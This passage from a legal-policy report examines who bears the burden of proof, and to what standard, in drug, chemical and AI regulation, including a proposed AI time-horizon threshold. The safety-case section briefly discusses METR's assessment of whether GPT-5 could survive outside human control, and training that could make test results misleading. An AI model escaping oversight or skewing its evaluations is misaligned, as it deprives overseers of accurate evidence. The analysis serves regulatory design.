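Putting the burden of proof on applicants leaves open how much evidence they must provide. New drug applicants carry the burden throughout, but the FDA has considerable freedom to decide what satisfies it. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued 6,763 studies linked to the new drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. The number of studies per approval fell steadily, and from 2017 the most common number was one. Kaplan notes that this may speed up access to treatments but raises concerns about the strength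 of the evidence. By December 2026, a trade column, Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, described reliance on one trial as the agency's approval standard.

Under a developer-burden rule, applicants also depend on the agency having enough staff, because every delay in review prolongs a restriction, whether or not the product deserves one. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 after a mass departure of staff the year before, and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the shortage was affecting drug companies. Before 1962, a drug application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Automatic clearance protects applicants from slow officials, but it also lets an overloaded agency clear products that nobody has examined. A drafter has to say what happens when the agency misses its deadline, because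 automatic clearance would turn a developer-burden rule into a regulator-burden rule for every system the agency did not review in time.

### Benzene: the agency proves a significant risk

In the Benzene case, an agency tried to shift the burden without authority from Congress. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for workers' exposure to benzene, an industrial chemical that can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. OSHA applied its general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to presume that no level is safe unless there is clear proof of a safe one, and to set the lowest limit that industry can feasibly meet. It did not base the new limit on a finding that 10 parts per million was dangerous.

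The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the limit in 1980. Three justices concluded that OSHA had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million "at least more likely than not" presented a significant risk to health. They started from the default in US administrative proceedings that whoever proposes a rule has to justify it. Congress had moved the burden to industry in some other laws on toxic substances, but not in the law OSHA was acting under. A fourth justice agreed that OSHA had exceeded its powers by making industry prove that a safe level existed.

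The burden the three justices described was not especially heavy. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientific opinion supported them. The justices wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of death would plainly be insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance significant. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, or roughly one worker in 2,000 over a 45-year career. OSHA might have argued that this risk was significant, but it made no such finding, so it lost without the court deciding how dangerous benzene was.

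The agency later showed that it could carry the burden. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust in 1981, and the agency's second benzene rule, *Benzene* (1987), lowered the limit to 1 part per million after all. But Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay*, calculated that workers' exposures above that limit between 1978 and 1987 would eventually cause between 30 and 490 additional deaths from leukaemia. Not all of those deaths were due to the burden of proof, because OSHA took seven years after the ruling to issue a new limit. Still, the estimate shows that a wrong clearance can lead to deaths even when the regulator eventually wins.

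The burden became much heavier when OSHA tried to regulate many substances at once. The agency estimated that a set of new limits for air contaminants would together prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's (1992) summary, the court found this total inadequate because OSHA had generally not quantified or explained the risk of each substance. An AI regulator that had to build a separate case for every model and version would face a similar workload, unless it could rely mainly on an official test result.

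Legislators can make the regulator's task easier by changing what it has to prove. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about lead additives in petrol, the D.C. Circuit held that a law against emissions that "will endanger" public health allowed the agency to act on a significant risk, before any harm occurred. A time-horizon threshold goes further, because the legislature has already decided that a certain capability warrants control, and the regulator has to prove only that a system has it.

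### Chemicals: three ways to treat missing data

Chemicals law sometimes puts the burden of proof on the regulator and sometimes on the company, and a single statute can do both. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which Congress substantially amended in 2016, treated new chemicals differently from those already in use. The EU's REACH regulation of 2006, which invokes the precautionary principle, has separate procedures for registering, authorising and restricting chemicals.

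| Decision | Who has to show what | If the evidence is lacking |
|---|---|---|
| US, new chemical, before 2016 | EPA, that there are grounds to intervene | The company could start production after a 90-day review period |
| US, new chemical, from 2016 | The company supplies information, and EPA must make a finding before production | EPA must restrict the chemical until there is enough information |
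| US, existing chemical, before and after 2016 | EPA, that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The chemical stays in use |
| EU registration | The company, by filing the required data | The company may not sell the chemical in quantities of a tonne or more a year |
| EU authorisation | Authorities, that the chemical has certain hazardous properties; then the company, that it controls the risk or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists | Use continues if the authorities fail, and ends if the company fails |
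| EU restriction | Authorities, that there is an unacceptable risk | The chemical stays in use |

None of these provisions states the required strength of evidence as a percentage. Courts reviewed whether substantial evidence supported EPA's restrictions on existing chemicals. REACH requires scientific evidence of "probable serious effects" before a chemical whose hazards fall outside its named categories enters the authorisation procedure.

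Before 2016, EPA had difficulty obtaining data. It could make companies carry out and pay for tests, but it first had to justify the order in a formal rule, usually by finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk. *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988) eased this requirement by allowing EPA to act on a well-founded suspicion, without proof that a risk was more likely than not. A court could still set the rule aside if the record lacked substantial evidence. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in use when the agency began reviewing them. An agency in that position cannot easily order tests because it lacks the evidence that tests would provide.

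EPA's attempt to ban asbestos shows that a regulator may have to prove much more than harm. The agency spent about ten years preparing a rule that banned most uses, but a federal court overturned most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Although nobody seriously disputed that asbestos causes cancer, EPA lost largely because the Toxic Substances Control Act also required it to choose the least burdensome adequate measure, and the court held that it had not properly considered the alternatives. In 2016 Congress removed that requirement and made it easier for the agency to order tests. EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the type still in commercial use in the United States, in 2024. The agency carried the burden for existing chemicals under both versions of the Act, so much of the earlier failure was due to the additional findings it had to make and its limited access to data.

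Registration under REACH has a different weakness. Its "no data, no market" rule puts a burden of production on the company, which must file information, but nobody has to approve the chemical before sale. The European Chemicals Agency has repeatedly found important information missing from the files it examined closely. If an AI statute let developers clear their own systems by filing a test report, officials would need to check enough reports to make it risky for developers to file careless or selective ones.

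### Hecht-Pharma: doubt about the category itself

The closest legal precedent for a time-horizon dispute is a case about fermented red rice capsules, which the German company Hecht-Pharma was selling as a food supplement in 2002. The capsules contained monacolin K, which is the same substance as the cholesterol drug lovastatin. The recommended dose supplied 1.33 to 4 milligrams a day, compared with 10 to 80 for the drug. A German authority banned the capsules as an unauthorised medicine.

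Nobody had shown that such a small dose had a pharmacological effect, but nobody could rule it out. The EU directive on medicines applied "in cases of doubt" if a product might be both a medicine and something else. A German appeal court took this to cover doubt about the facts and upheld the ban. Germany's highest administrative court then asked the EU's judges whether that reading was correct and, if so, how probable it had to be that the product was a medicine.

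In *Hecht-Pharma v Bezirksregierung Lüneburg* (2009), the European Court of Justice held that the EU medicines directive does not apply to a product unless it has been scientifically established to be a medicine by function. The directive's "doubt" provision covers only products that meet two legal definitions at once, so it does not bring in a product that merely might meet one of them. The court also reasoned that the directive protects the free movement of goods as well as health, so health protection could not justify entirely disproportionate barriers to trade. It did not say how probable the classification would have to be, and it accepted that two member states might reach different conclusions from the same science.

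The regulator therefore carried the burden of proof on classification, even though EU law makes the applicant prove a medicine's quality, safety and efficacy once the product is in that category. Three months later, the European Court of Justice held in *BIOS v Saarland* (2009) that a product that cannot restore, correct or modify bodily functions is not a medicine by function, even if it poses a health risk at its normal dose. By the same reasoning, an official who considers a 6-hour AI system dangerous could not classify it as above an 8-hour threshold for that reason, and would need some other legal power to act on the danger.

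The case also shows that an AI statute that applied "in cases of doubt" might leave the burden on the regulator, even if its drafters meant to shift it. To shift the burden, the clause should state directly that a system counts as above the threshold when the evidence is inconclusive.

### Conditions under which each allocation has worked

Placing the burden of proof on the developer has worked best where the developer is able to meet it. Drug companies know that they need well-controlled trials, and the FDA can judge the results against an established method. An AI developer would need the same certainty about tasks, scaffolds and the required precision. The agency also needs enough staff to review each application, and the public must be able to tolerate the wait. If any of these conditions is missing, the rule can restrict a product because the test is unsettled or the agency has a backlog,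 rather than because of anything about the product itself.

Putting the burden on the regulator has worked where officials could collect evidence before proving danger and had to prove only a narrow fact. OSHA succeeded with cotton dust, and eventually with benzene, once it made specific findings of risk. EPA struggled when it needed evidence before it could collect more and also had to defend its choice of remedy. If the regulator carries the burden for AI, it therefore needs the power to demand access to any system that might be near the threshold, without first finding that the system is above it.

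Classification also needs to be fast, because at the recent pace the horizons of leading models grow about sevenfold in a year. If a regulator took a year to prove that one system was above 8 hours, the leading systems might already be at 55 hours by the time it won its case.

EU medicines law and REACH authorisation divide the burden of proof by stage. Authorities first establish that a product belongs in the regulated category, and the company then has to justify putting it on the market or continuing to use it. An AI statute could follow the same order. The regulator would prove that a system exceeds the time-horizon threshold, and the developer would then prove that it can deploy the system safely. The regulator would have to base its proof on an official test that it can order and complete before release, because the developer would not have to prove anything until the first stage ended.

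## How AI rules and company safety frameworks place the burden

Unlike EU medicines law, the EU AI Act first presumes that a large AI model belongs in the regulated category, then leaves the developer to argue that it does not. California's legislature considered a similar rule in 2024 and dropped it, while some AI companies adopted one voluntarily. None of these rules uses a time horizon as its legal threshold, but someone drafting a rule that does can borrow from their wording and learn from its gaps.

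### The EU presumption

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) apply to those "with systemic risk". Their developers ("providers" in the Act) must evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

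Training compute is a convenient trigger because a provider can estimate it before training and an official can check it afterwards. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports compute thresholds for these reasons, but only as a filter for selecting models for closer scrutiny, because compute is an imprecise measure of danger. It cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a model trained just under the limit could match one trained three years earlier with 16 times as much compute. The Commission can change the limit to account for such improvements.

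*Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate their compute before the main training run starts. They report the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how they calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold still has to monitor its compute use, because later training counts towards the total.

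The provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The guidelines call for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. They also strongly recommend including any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's size, its training methods and the tools it is likely to use.

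The guidelines put "the burden of adducing evidence" on the provider, which could mean only a burden of production. But Article 52 requires the Commission to reject the provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risks. The provider therefore also carries a burden of persuasion, because it loses if its evidence falls short.

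It is less clear how strong the evidence must be. Under the guidelines, the test is whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. On one reading that is demanding, because a slight doubt would not be manifest. But calling a presumption into question takes less than disproving it, and Article 52 uses the stronger word "demonstrate". The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Article 52 also has no express rule for a provider whose arguments are well substantiated but do not settle the matter. A drafter can avoid both problems by using one verb throughout and, as *Hecht-Pharma* also suggests, stating what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

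### A moving comparison

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. If the leading models have time horizons of 12 hours, a provider that notifies a model with a 4-hour horizon can argue that its model is well behind them. The same argument would have failed a year earlier, when 4 hours might have been the best result of any model. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category, building the uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it.

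A fixed 8-hour threshold avoids that uncertainty, but nearly every new model may eventually exceed it. The burden of proof would then matter only for the weakest models on the market. Under the EU's approach, the regulated class stays small because older levels of capability can drop out of it.

Under the guidelines, a provider cannot avoid classification by showing that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe. Safeguards count later, when the provider has to show how it manages the risk. A time-horizon statute needs to separate capability from safeguards in the same way, or hearings on whether a system can do 8-hour tasks will turn into hearings on how well its developer monitors it.

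Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class when the provider is told of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information behind the decision turns out to be seriously incomplete or wrong. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties will have applied throughout. Before a rejection, the provider can see the file and respond to a draft decision, and the final decision must give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for that decision, and the model stays in the class while the provider waits.

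### When the Commission has to make the case

The burden shifts to the Commission when a model does not meet the compute threshold. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the regulated class. An annex to the Act lists the factors it should consider, including the amount and quality of training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. A time horizon could serve as evidence of autonomy, but the annex does not assign weights to these factors or specify how sure the Commission must be.

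Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, a panel of independent scientists can prompt a designation by sending a formal alert to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. The panel may send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk or belongs in the class, but a designation requires more than suspicion.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify the Commission about it. The duties then apply from when the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not exempt the provider. When the Commission designates a model for equivalent capabilities, the duties start only when it informs the provider. This difference makes sense because a provider can count its own training operations but may not be able to predict how the Commission will weigh a long list of factors.

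Once the Commission has designated a model for equivalent capabilities, the burden returns to the provider. The provider must wait at least six months to request reassessment and needs "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A better analysis of the old test results might not qualify. This rule would be harsh for a time-horizon threshold, because a developer should be able to rely on a correction such as the one METR made to its code in March 2026, even when the system has not changed.

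As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have announced any successful rebuttal or any designation on its own initiative. It has a channel for notifications and reassessment requests, so the lack of public decisions does not prove that nobody has used the procedure. However, designation was not a priority for the Commission, which had put off work on the designation criteria, according to an internal document reported by Bertuzzi (2026) in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

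The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover and have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it prefers technical talks with companies and keeps its formal powers in reserve. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

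Officials may not be able to check what providers tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November whose signatories objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify compute figures and evaluation results. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) adds that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. This weakens the provider's burden in practice, because a company that must "demonstrate" something also chooses how to demonstrate it.

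### California's limited duty exemption

California nearly adopted a rule that placed a stricter burden on developers. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, then titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. It required developers of the largest models to decide, before training, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". By April, the bill had become the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and let developers choose whether to seek it. Qualifying exempted a developer from most of the bill's duties; otherwise, the developer had to take precautions such as building in a way to shut the model down.

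The test itself stayed the same. A developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone create a weapon that could cause mass casualties, or that it "may come close" to one after allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for changes people might make after training.

Together, these conditions would require an estimate well below an 8-hour threshold. If the upper end of a system's interval is twice its estimate, and better software around the model could raise its horizon by half, the estimate would have to be below 2 hours 40 minutes (8 divided by 2, then by 1.5), even without a safety margin. The word "reasonably" gives an official some room to accept a higher figure, but nobody could tell in advance how much.

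Since nobody can test a model before training it, the bill also let developers seek the exemption by comparing a planned model with another model. As *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains, a developer could argue that its model would be strictly weaker than an existing one that already had the exemption, or than one outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The first company to reach a new level of capability would have to do the difficult work, and others could rely on the result. A time-horizon statute could allow the same kind of comparison. If officials had cleared a system at 5 hours, the developer of a smaller model that did consistently worse on the same tasks would not need a full study of its own.

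Critics argued that the exemption required developers to prove a negative about a model that did not yet exist. They said the allowance for later changes was a particular problem for open-weight models, because a developer cannot control what others do with published weights. They also objected that developers had to certify their conclusion under penalty of perjury, which made an honest mistake look like a possible crime. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi replied that opponents had misrepresented the exemption and that it protected smaller developers, because someone else would usually have trained a bigger model already and most developers could qualify by comparison.

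Both sides were partly right. Companies behind the leaders could easily get the exemption by comparison, but a company at the frontier, the bill's main target, could not. It could not reasonably rule out much before training, so it would have had to accept the full set of duties. This was tolerable because the duties were precautions and not a ban, but officials could learn little from the exemption about which frontier models were dangerous.

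In June 2024, the California Assembly's committee analysis *SB 1047* proposed eliminating the exemption, and later versions of the bill left it out. Opponents still objected to the signed statements that remained. Context Fund complained in its *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* that a developer could face criminal liability for a statement about the future based on an ambiguous definition of harm. Some close readers of the bill instead regretted losing the exemption, because without it the developer of a large but plainly harmless model had to bear the same costs as everyone else, with no gain in safety.

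The legislature then lowered the standard for the duties themselves. Until August, the bill would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the change to "reasonable care", a standard from accident law that concerns a developer's conduct and does not require the developer to show anything about the model. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

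A year later Newsom signed a different law, SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, follow that framework, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Each company sets its own capability thresholds and standard of proof. The law does not require anyone to prove which side of a threshold a model is on, but the state can sue a company that does not follow its published framework.

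### "Cannot rule out"

SB 53 and much of the EU system depend on companies' own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks has practical effect. From October 2024 until early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was unusually clear in placing the burden of proof on the company. It defined capability thresholds that would require stronger safeguards. To stay under the weaker safeguards, Anthropic needed strong evidence that a model did not have the capability in question, including evidence that testers had tried hard enough to bring it out. Without that evidence, the company had to act as though the model had passed the threshold.

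Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model. Although it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed, it released the model with stronger protection against theft and with filters against questions about such weapons.

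OpenAI reached similar decisions without such an explicit default. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models with "High" capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it took the same precaution for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

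These decisions are good evidence that a company can work under a rule that treats doubtful systems as above the line, but weaker evidence for applying that rule to a ban. Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex all went on sale. Restricting them wrongly would have meant extra security and some refused questions, which the companies could tolerate. If the rule had blocked release, they would have had a much stronger reason to conclude that they could rule the danger out.

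The policy also shows how a developer's burden can become easier to meet as tests become less informative. Anthropic had a separate threshold for AI research, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. By the time of Claude Opus 4.6, most of the automated tests for this threshold had become too easy, so Anthropic's system card, the report it publishes with each model, relied largely on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Their opinion is relevant, since they use the model every day and know the job. But they work for the company that wanted to release the model, and an outside official could not reproduce their judgment.

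Anthropic's older policy set a rough time-horizon checkpoint, which a model reached when it could perform a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have stronger security and better studies of the risk ready by then, but a model that reached the checkpoint did not automatically count as dangerous. An early checkpoint like this needs less proof than a threshold that triggers a ban, because crossing it mostly means more work for the developer.

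### The inability safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several ways to make one for AI. The simplest is an inability argument, that the system cannot do the harm even if someone wants it to. A developer would submit this kind of argument to show that its system is below a time-horizon threshold.

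*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out how a developer can argue that its system does not pose a serious risk of cyberattacks. The developer first lists ways the system might cause serious harm, such as helping a beginner break into a company's network. For each, it identifies an ability the system would need and picks test tasks that are no harder than the real task. It then shows that the system fails those tests even when skilled testers give it good tools and enough computing time. A system that fails them presumably cannot do the real task either.

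The argument can fail at any of these steps, even if the measurement is precise. The developer may have missed a route to harm, the test tasks may be harder than the real attack in some respect, or the testers may not have elicited the system's full capability. The argument also becomes outdated when someone builds better tools around the model. An official reviewing it therefore has to examine the reasoning as well as the score.

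In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR argued that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research or by surviving on its own outside human control. One reason it gave was the model's time horizon of just over two hours, since such projects would take people far longer. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model, because certain kinds of training could have made the test results misleading.

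A system with a short horizon can still sometimes complete long tasks. For a system with a 2-hour horizon and the slope that METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6, the fitted curve predicts success on about 14% of attempts at 40-hour tasks. Ten independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but it is not close to zero. The argument from a short horizon works best for harms that require many long steps to succeed in a row, and is weak where one success in many cheap attempts is enough.

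A time horizon below the legal threshold shows only that the system is outside the regulated class. That is all a classification clause requires, but a developer claiming the system is harmless must also make the rest of the inability case.

### Company frameworks in late 2026

Inability arguments become harder to make as models improve, and Anthropic changed its policy partly for that reason. When it introduced version 3 in February 2026, it explained that its models could now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. It could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, so the evidence could not meet a burden of proving either low or high risk.

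Version 3 of Anthropic's policy relies less on proving which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, which describe what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. Outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to stop training or releasing more capable models whenever the required safeguards were not ready. The new policy is more candid about what tests can establish, but it leaves outsiders with less to enforce, because the result depends on the company's judgment of the overall risk, whereas a failed showing used to have a definite consequence.

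OpenAI added safety cases in November 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* includes them in a process with one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The first review extends the burden to an earlier stage than most laws do. A time-horizon rule that applies only at release would not cover a model that the developer's staff use before then.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. It also sets lower alert thresholds, so that the company has warning before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity. Google had not found that the model was at the critical level, but it thought a version released in the following months might be, and it prepared a response.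 The alert works like the margin in SB 1047 but has a milder consequence.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models connects these voluntary rules to the law. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it. Signatories define in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, include a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if they themselves find the risk acceptable. The AI Office can question that finding afterwards.

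| Rule | Trigger | Who must show what | How strongly | If unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rebuttal | More than 10^25 training operations | Provider: the model presents no systemic risks | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments that "manifestly" question the presumption | Model stays in the class |
| EU AI Act, designation for equivalent capabilities | Commission initiative or scientists' alert | Commission: capabilities or impact are equivalent | Not stated | Model stays outside the class |
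| EU AI Act, reassessment | Provider's request, at least six months after designation | Provider: the model no longer presents systemic risks | "Objective, detailed and new reasons" | Designation stands |
| EU code of practice | Model with systemic risk | Signatory: the risk is acceptable | Its own criteria, with a safety margin | Signatory may not go ahead |
| SB 1047, early versions | Very large model, before training | Developer: no hazardous capability, or close to one | "Reasonably exclude", with a safety margin | Full duties apply |
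| SB 53 | Large developer of a frontier model | Developer: publishes its framework and follows it | No standard for capability | No classification by the state |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to early 2026 | Model near a capability threshold | Anthropic: the model is below it | Strong evidence | Treated as above |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Regular risk reports | Anthropic: how much risk remains | No fixed standard of proof | Company's judgment |
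| OpenAI, High capability decisions | Signs that a model may be High | OpenAI decides whether to treat it as High | Definitive evidence not needed | Treated as High in the cases above |
| OpenAI, safety cases | Move from research to staff use or release | OpenAI: an evidence-based argument for safety | Judged in an internal review | Needs to pass the review before moving on |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level | Google DeepMind: risk is acceptable | Judged in a safety case review | Needs to pass the review before release |

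The EU's designation power and SB 53 set no standard of proof for capability. The other rules use words such as "reasonably", "sufficiently" and "strong" without giving a probability or a confidence level. An official could read "reasonably exclude" as allowing a 10% chance of error or only a 1% chance. Because METR's intervals are wide, that choice alone could change the highest measurement that would still clear a developer by several hours.

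## The standards courts recognise and apply by default

If a US statute requires a developer to "show" that its system is below the threshold and names no standard of proof, courts will almost certainly apply preponderance of the evidence. The developer then wins if the evidence makes it even slightly more likely that the system is below the threshold than above it. A legislature that put the burden on developers out of caution would get less caution than it expected, because under preponderance, which side bears the burden rarely decides a case. EU law has no such default, so the effect of omitting the standard from an EU regulation is harder to predict.

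### E.M.D. Sales: proving an exemption

The leading recent American decision concerns how to classify employees. E.M.D. Sales distributes food to grocery stores around Washington, D.C. Its sales representatives, who managed stock and took orders in the stores, sued for overtime pay. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 generally requires it after 40 hours a week but exempts "outside salesmen", who mainly make sales away from the employer's premises. The company did not deny the long hours but argued that the representatives were exempt. As the law firm Paul, Weiss points out, the Act does not specify who must prove an exemption or to what standard. Earlier court decisions had put the burden on the employer.

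The trial court ruled for the employees because the company had not proved the exemption by clear and convincing evidence. The Fourth Circuit, which covers the region, was the only federal appeals court that required this standard. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. It left the appeals court to decide whether the company would lose even under the lower standard.

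Congress can require a stricter standard by naming it or by using a legal term that already carries one. Patent law, for instance, provides that a patent is "presumed valid", and courts read those words as requiring a challenger to prove invalidity by clear and convincing evidence. A drafter who writes that a system is "presumed" to be above the threshold should therefore state how much evidence rebuts the presumption.

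The Constitution can also require a stricter standard of proof, as it does in some free speech cases and before a state ends a parent's rights. A developer that relied on *Freedman* to put the burden on the regulator could therefore also ask for one, but only if courts treated the release of a model as speech.

The remaining ground covers rare cases where the government takes "unusual coercive action" against an individual, such as revoking their citizenship. An order keeping an AI system off the market could be very costly, but it would usually target a company, and regulators routinely keep products off the market.

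The constitutional and coercive-action grounds both protect people from the government. They might justify a higher standard of proof for a regulator, but they give a court no reason to impose one on a developer. If Congress wants developers to meet the clear and convincing standard, it has to state that standard in the statute.

The employees argued that a stricter standard was fair because the employer controlled much of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that employers also hold "most of the cards" in discrimination cases, where preponderance applies. An AI developer's advantage is even greater, but a regulator who asked for a stricter standard on that basis would probably fail for the same reason. That outcome would make sense, because a stricter standard would burden open and secretive developers alike.

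The employees also pointed to the public's interest in fair wages. The Court replied that other workplace laws also serve important public interests, yet claims under them are decided by the ordinary standard, and that most legislation balances competing interests. The same reply would apply to an argument that AI risks are too serious for the preponderance standard, even if that might be a strong argument to make to a legislature.

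The standard also affects cases that never reach a final decision. Paul, Weiss notes that a stricter standard makes it harder for an employer to win before trial, which makes a settlement favourable to the employees more likely. Similarly, a developer whose system is near the threshold might accept a restriction that it could have contested successfully under the preponderance standard.

### Addington: when the Constitution requires more

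In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence, rather than a preponderance, before a state can confine someone indefinitely in a mental hospital. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him. He accepted that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous. Under preponderance, the two sides share the risk of error about equally, which the Court considered unfair when a mistake could injure the individual much more than it could harm the state.

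Addington wanted the criminal standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court refused, partly because psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that a state might never be able to meet that standard, and people who needed treatment would go without it. The Court also thought that doctors and relatives would have continuing opportunities to correct a wrong commitment.

A company that cannot sell a model is in a very different position from a person in a locked ward, so the ruling itself gives AI developers little help. The Court's reasoning about unattainable standards is more relevant, because a regulator that has to show that the whole of a wide interval lies above 8 hours may be unable to restrict most systems near the threshold, however carefully it tests them. The Court's point about correction also applies, because officials need less certainty for a classification that a new test can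 reverse than for a permanent one.

*Clear but Unconvincing* criticises *Addington*, arguing that the Court should have required proof beyond reasonable doubt and left experts and the legislature to deal with the unreliability of psychiatric opinion. The corresponding objection for AI is that lowering the standard of proof does not make a poor test more accurate. An agency that can improve the test in time should do so before asking for a lower standard.

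### Steadman: formal agency hearings

An agency would probably make most AI classifications. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets default rules for formal hearings, which are held when a statute requires the agency to decide "on the record" after hearing the parties. Whoever proposes a rule or order bears the burden of proof unless another statute provides otherwise, a default the justices applied in the Benzene case. The order must also be in accordance with "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence".

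In *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that those words set a preponderance standard. The commission had found that a manager of several mutual funds had committed fraud and other violations, and had permanently barred him from working with investment advisers or funds. He argued that the commission needed clear and convincing evidence because the penalties were so severe and the evidence of intent was indirect. Seven of the nine justices rejected the argument because Congress had already chosen the standard. They relied partly on the instruction in a 1946 House report that agencies weigh conflicting evidence and follow the preponderance.

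Justice Powell, in dissent, objected that courts had traditionally required clear and convincing proof of fraud. He added that many criminal penalties that require proof beyond reasonable doubt are much lighter than a lifetime ban. The manager had not made a constitutional claim, so the case does not rule one out. Still, if a preponderance of the evidence is enough for an order that ends a person's career, a developer will struggle to argue that the same Act requires more before an agency restricts one of its products.

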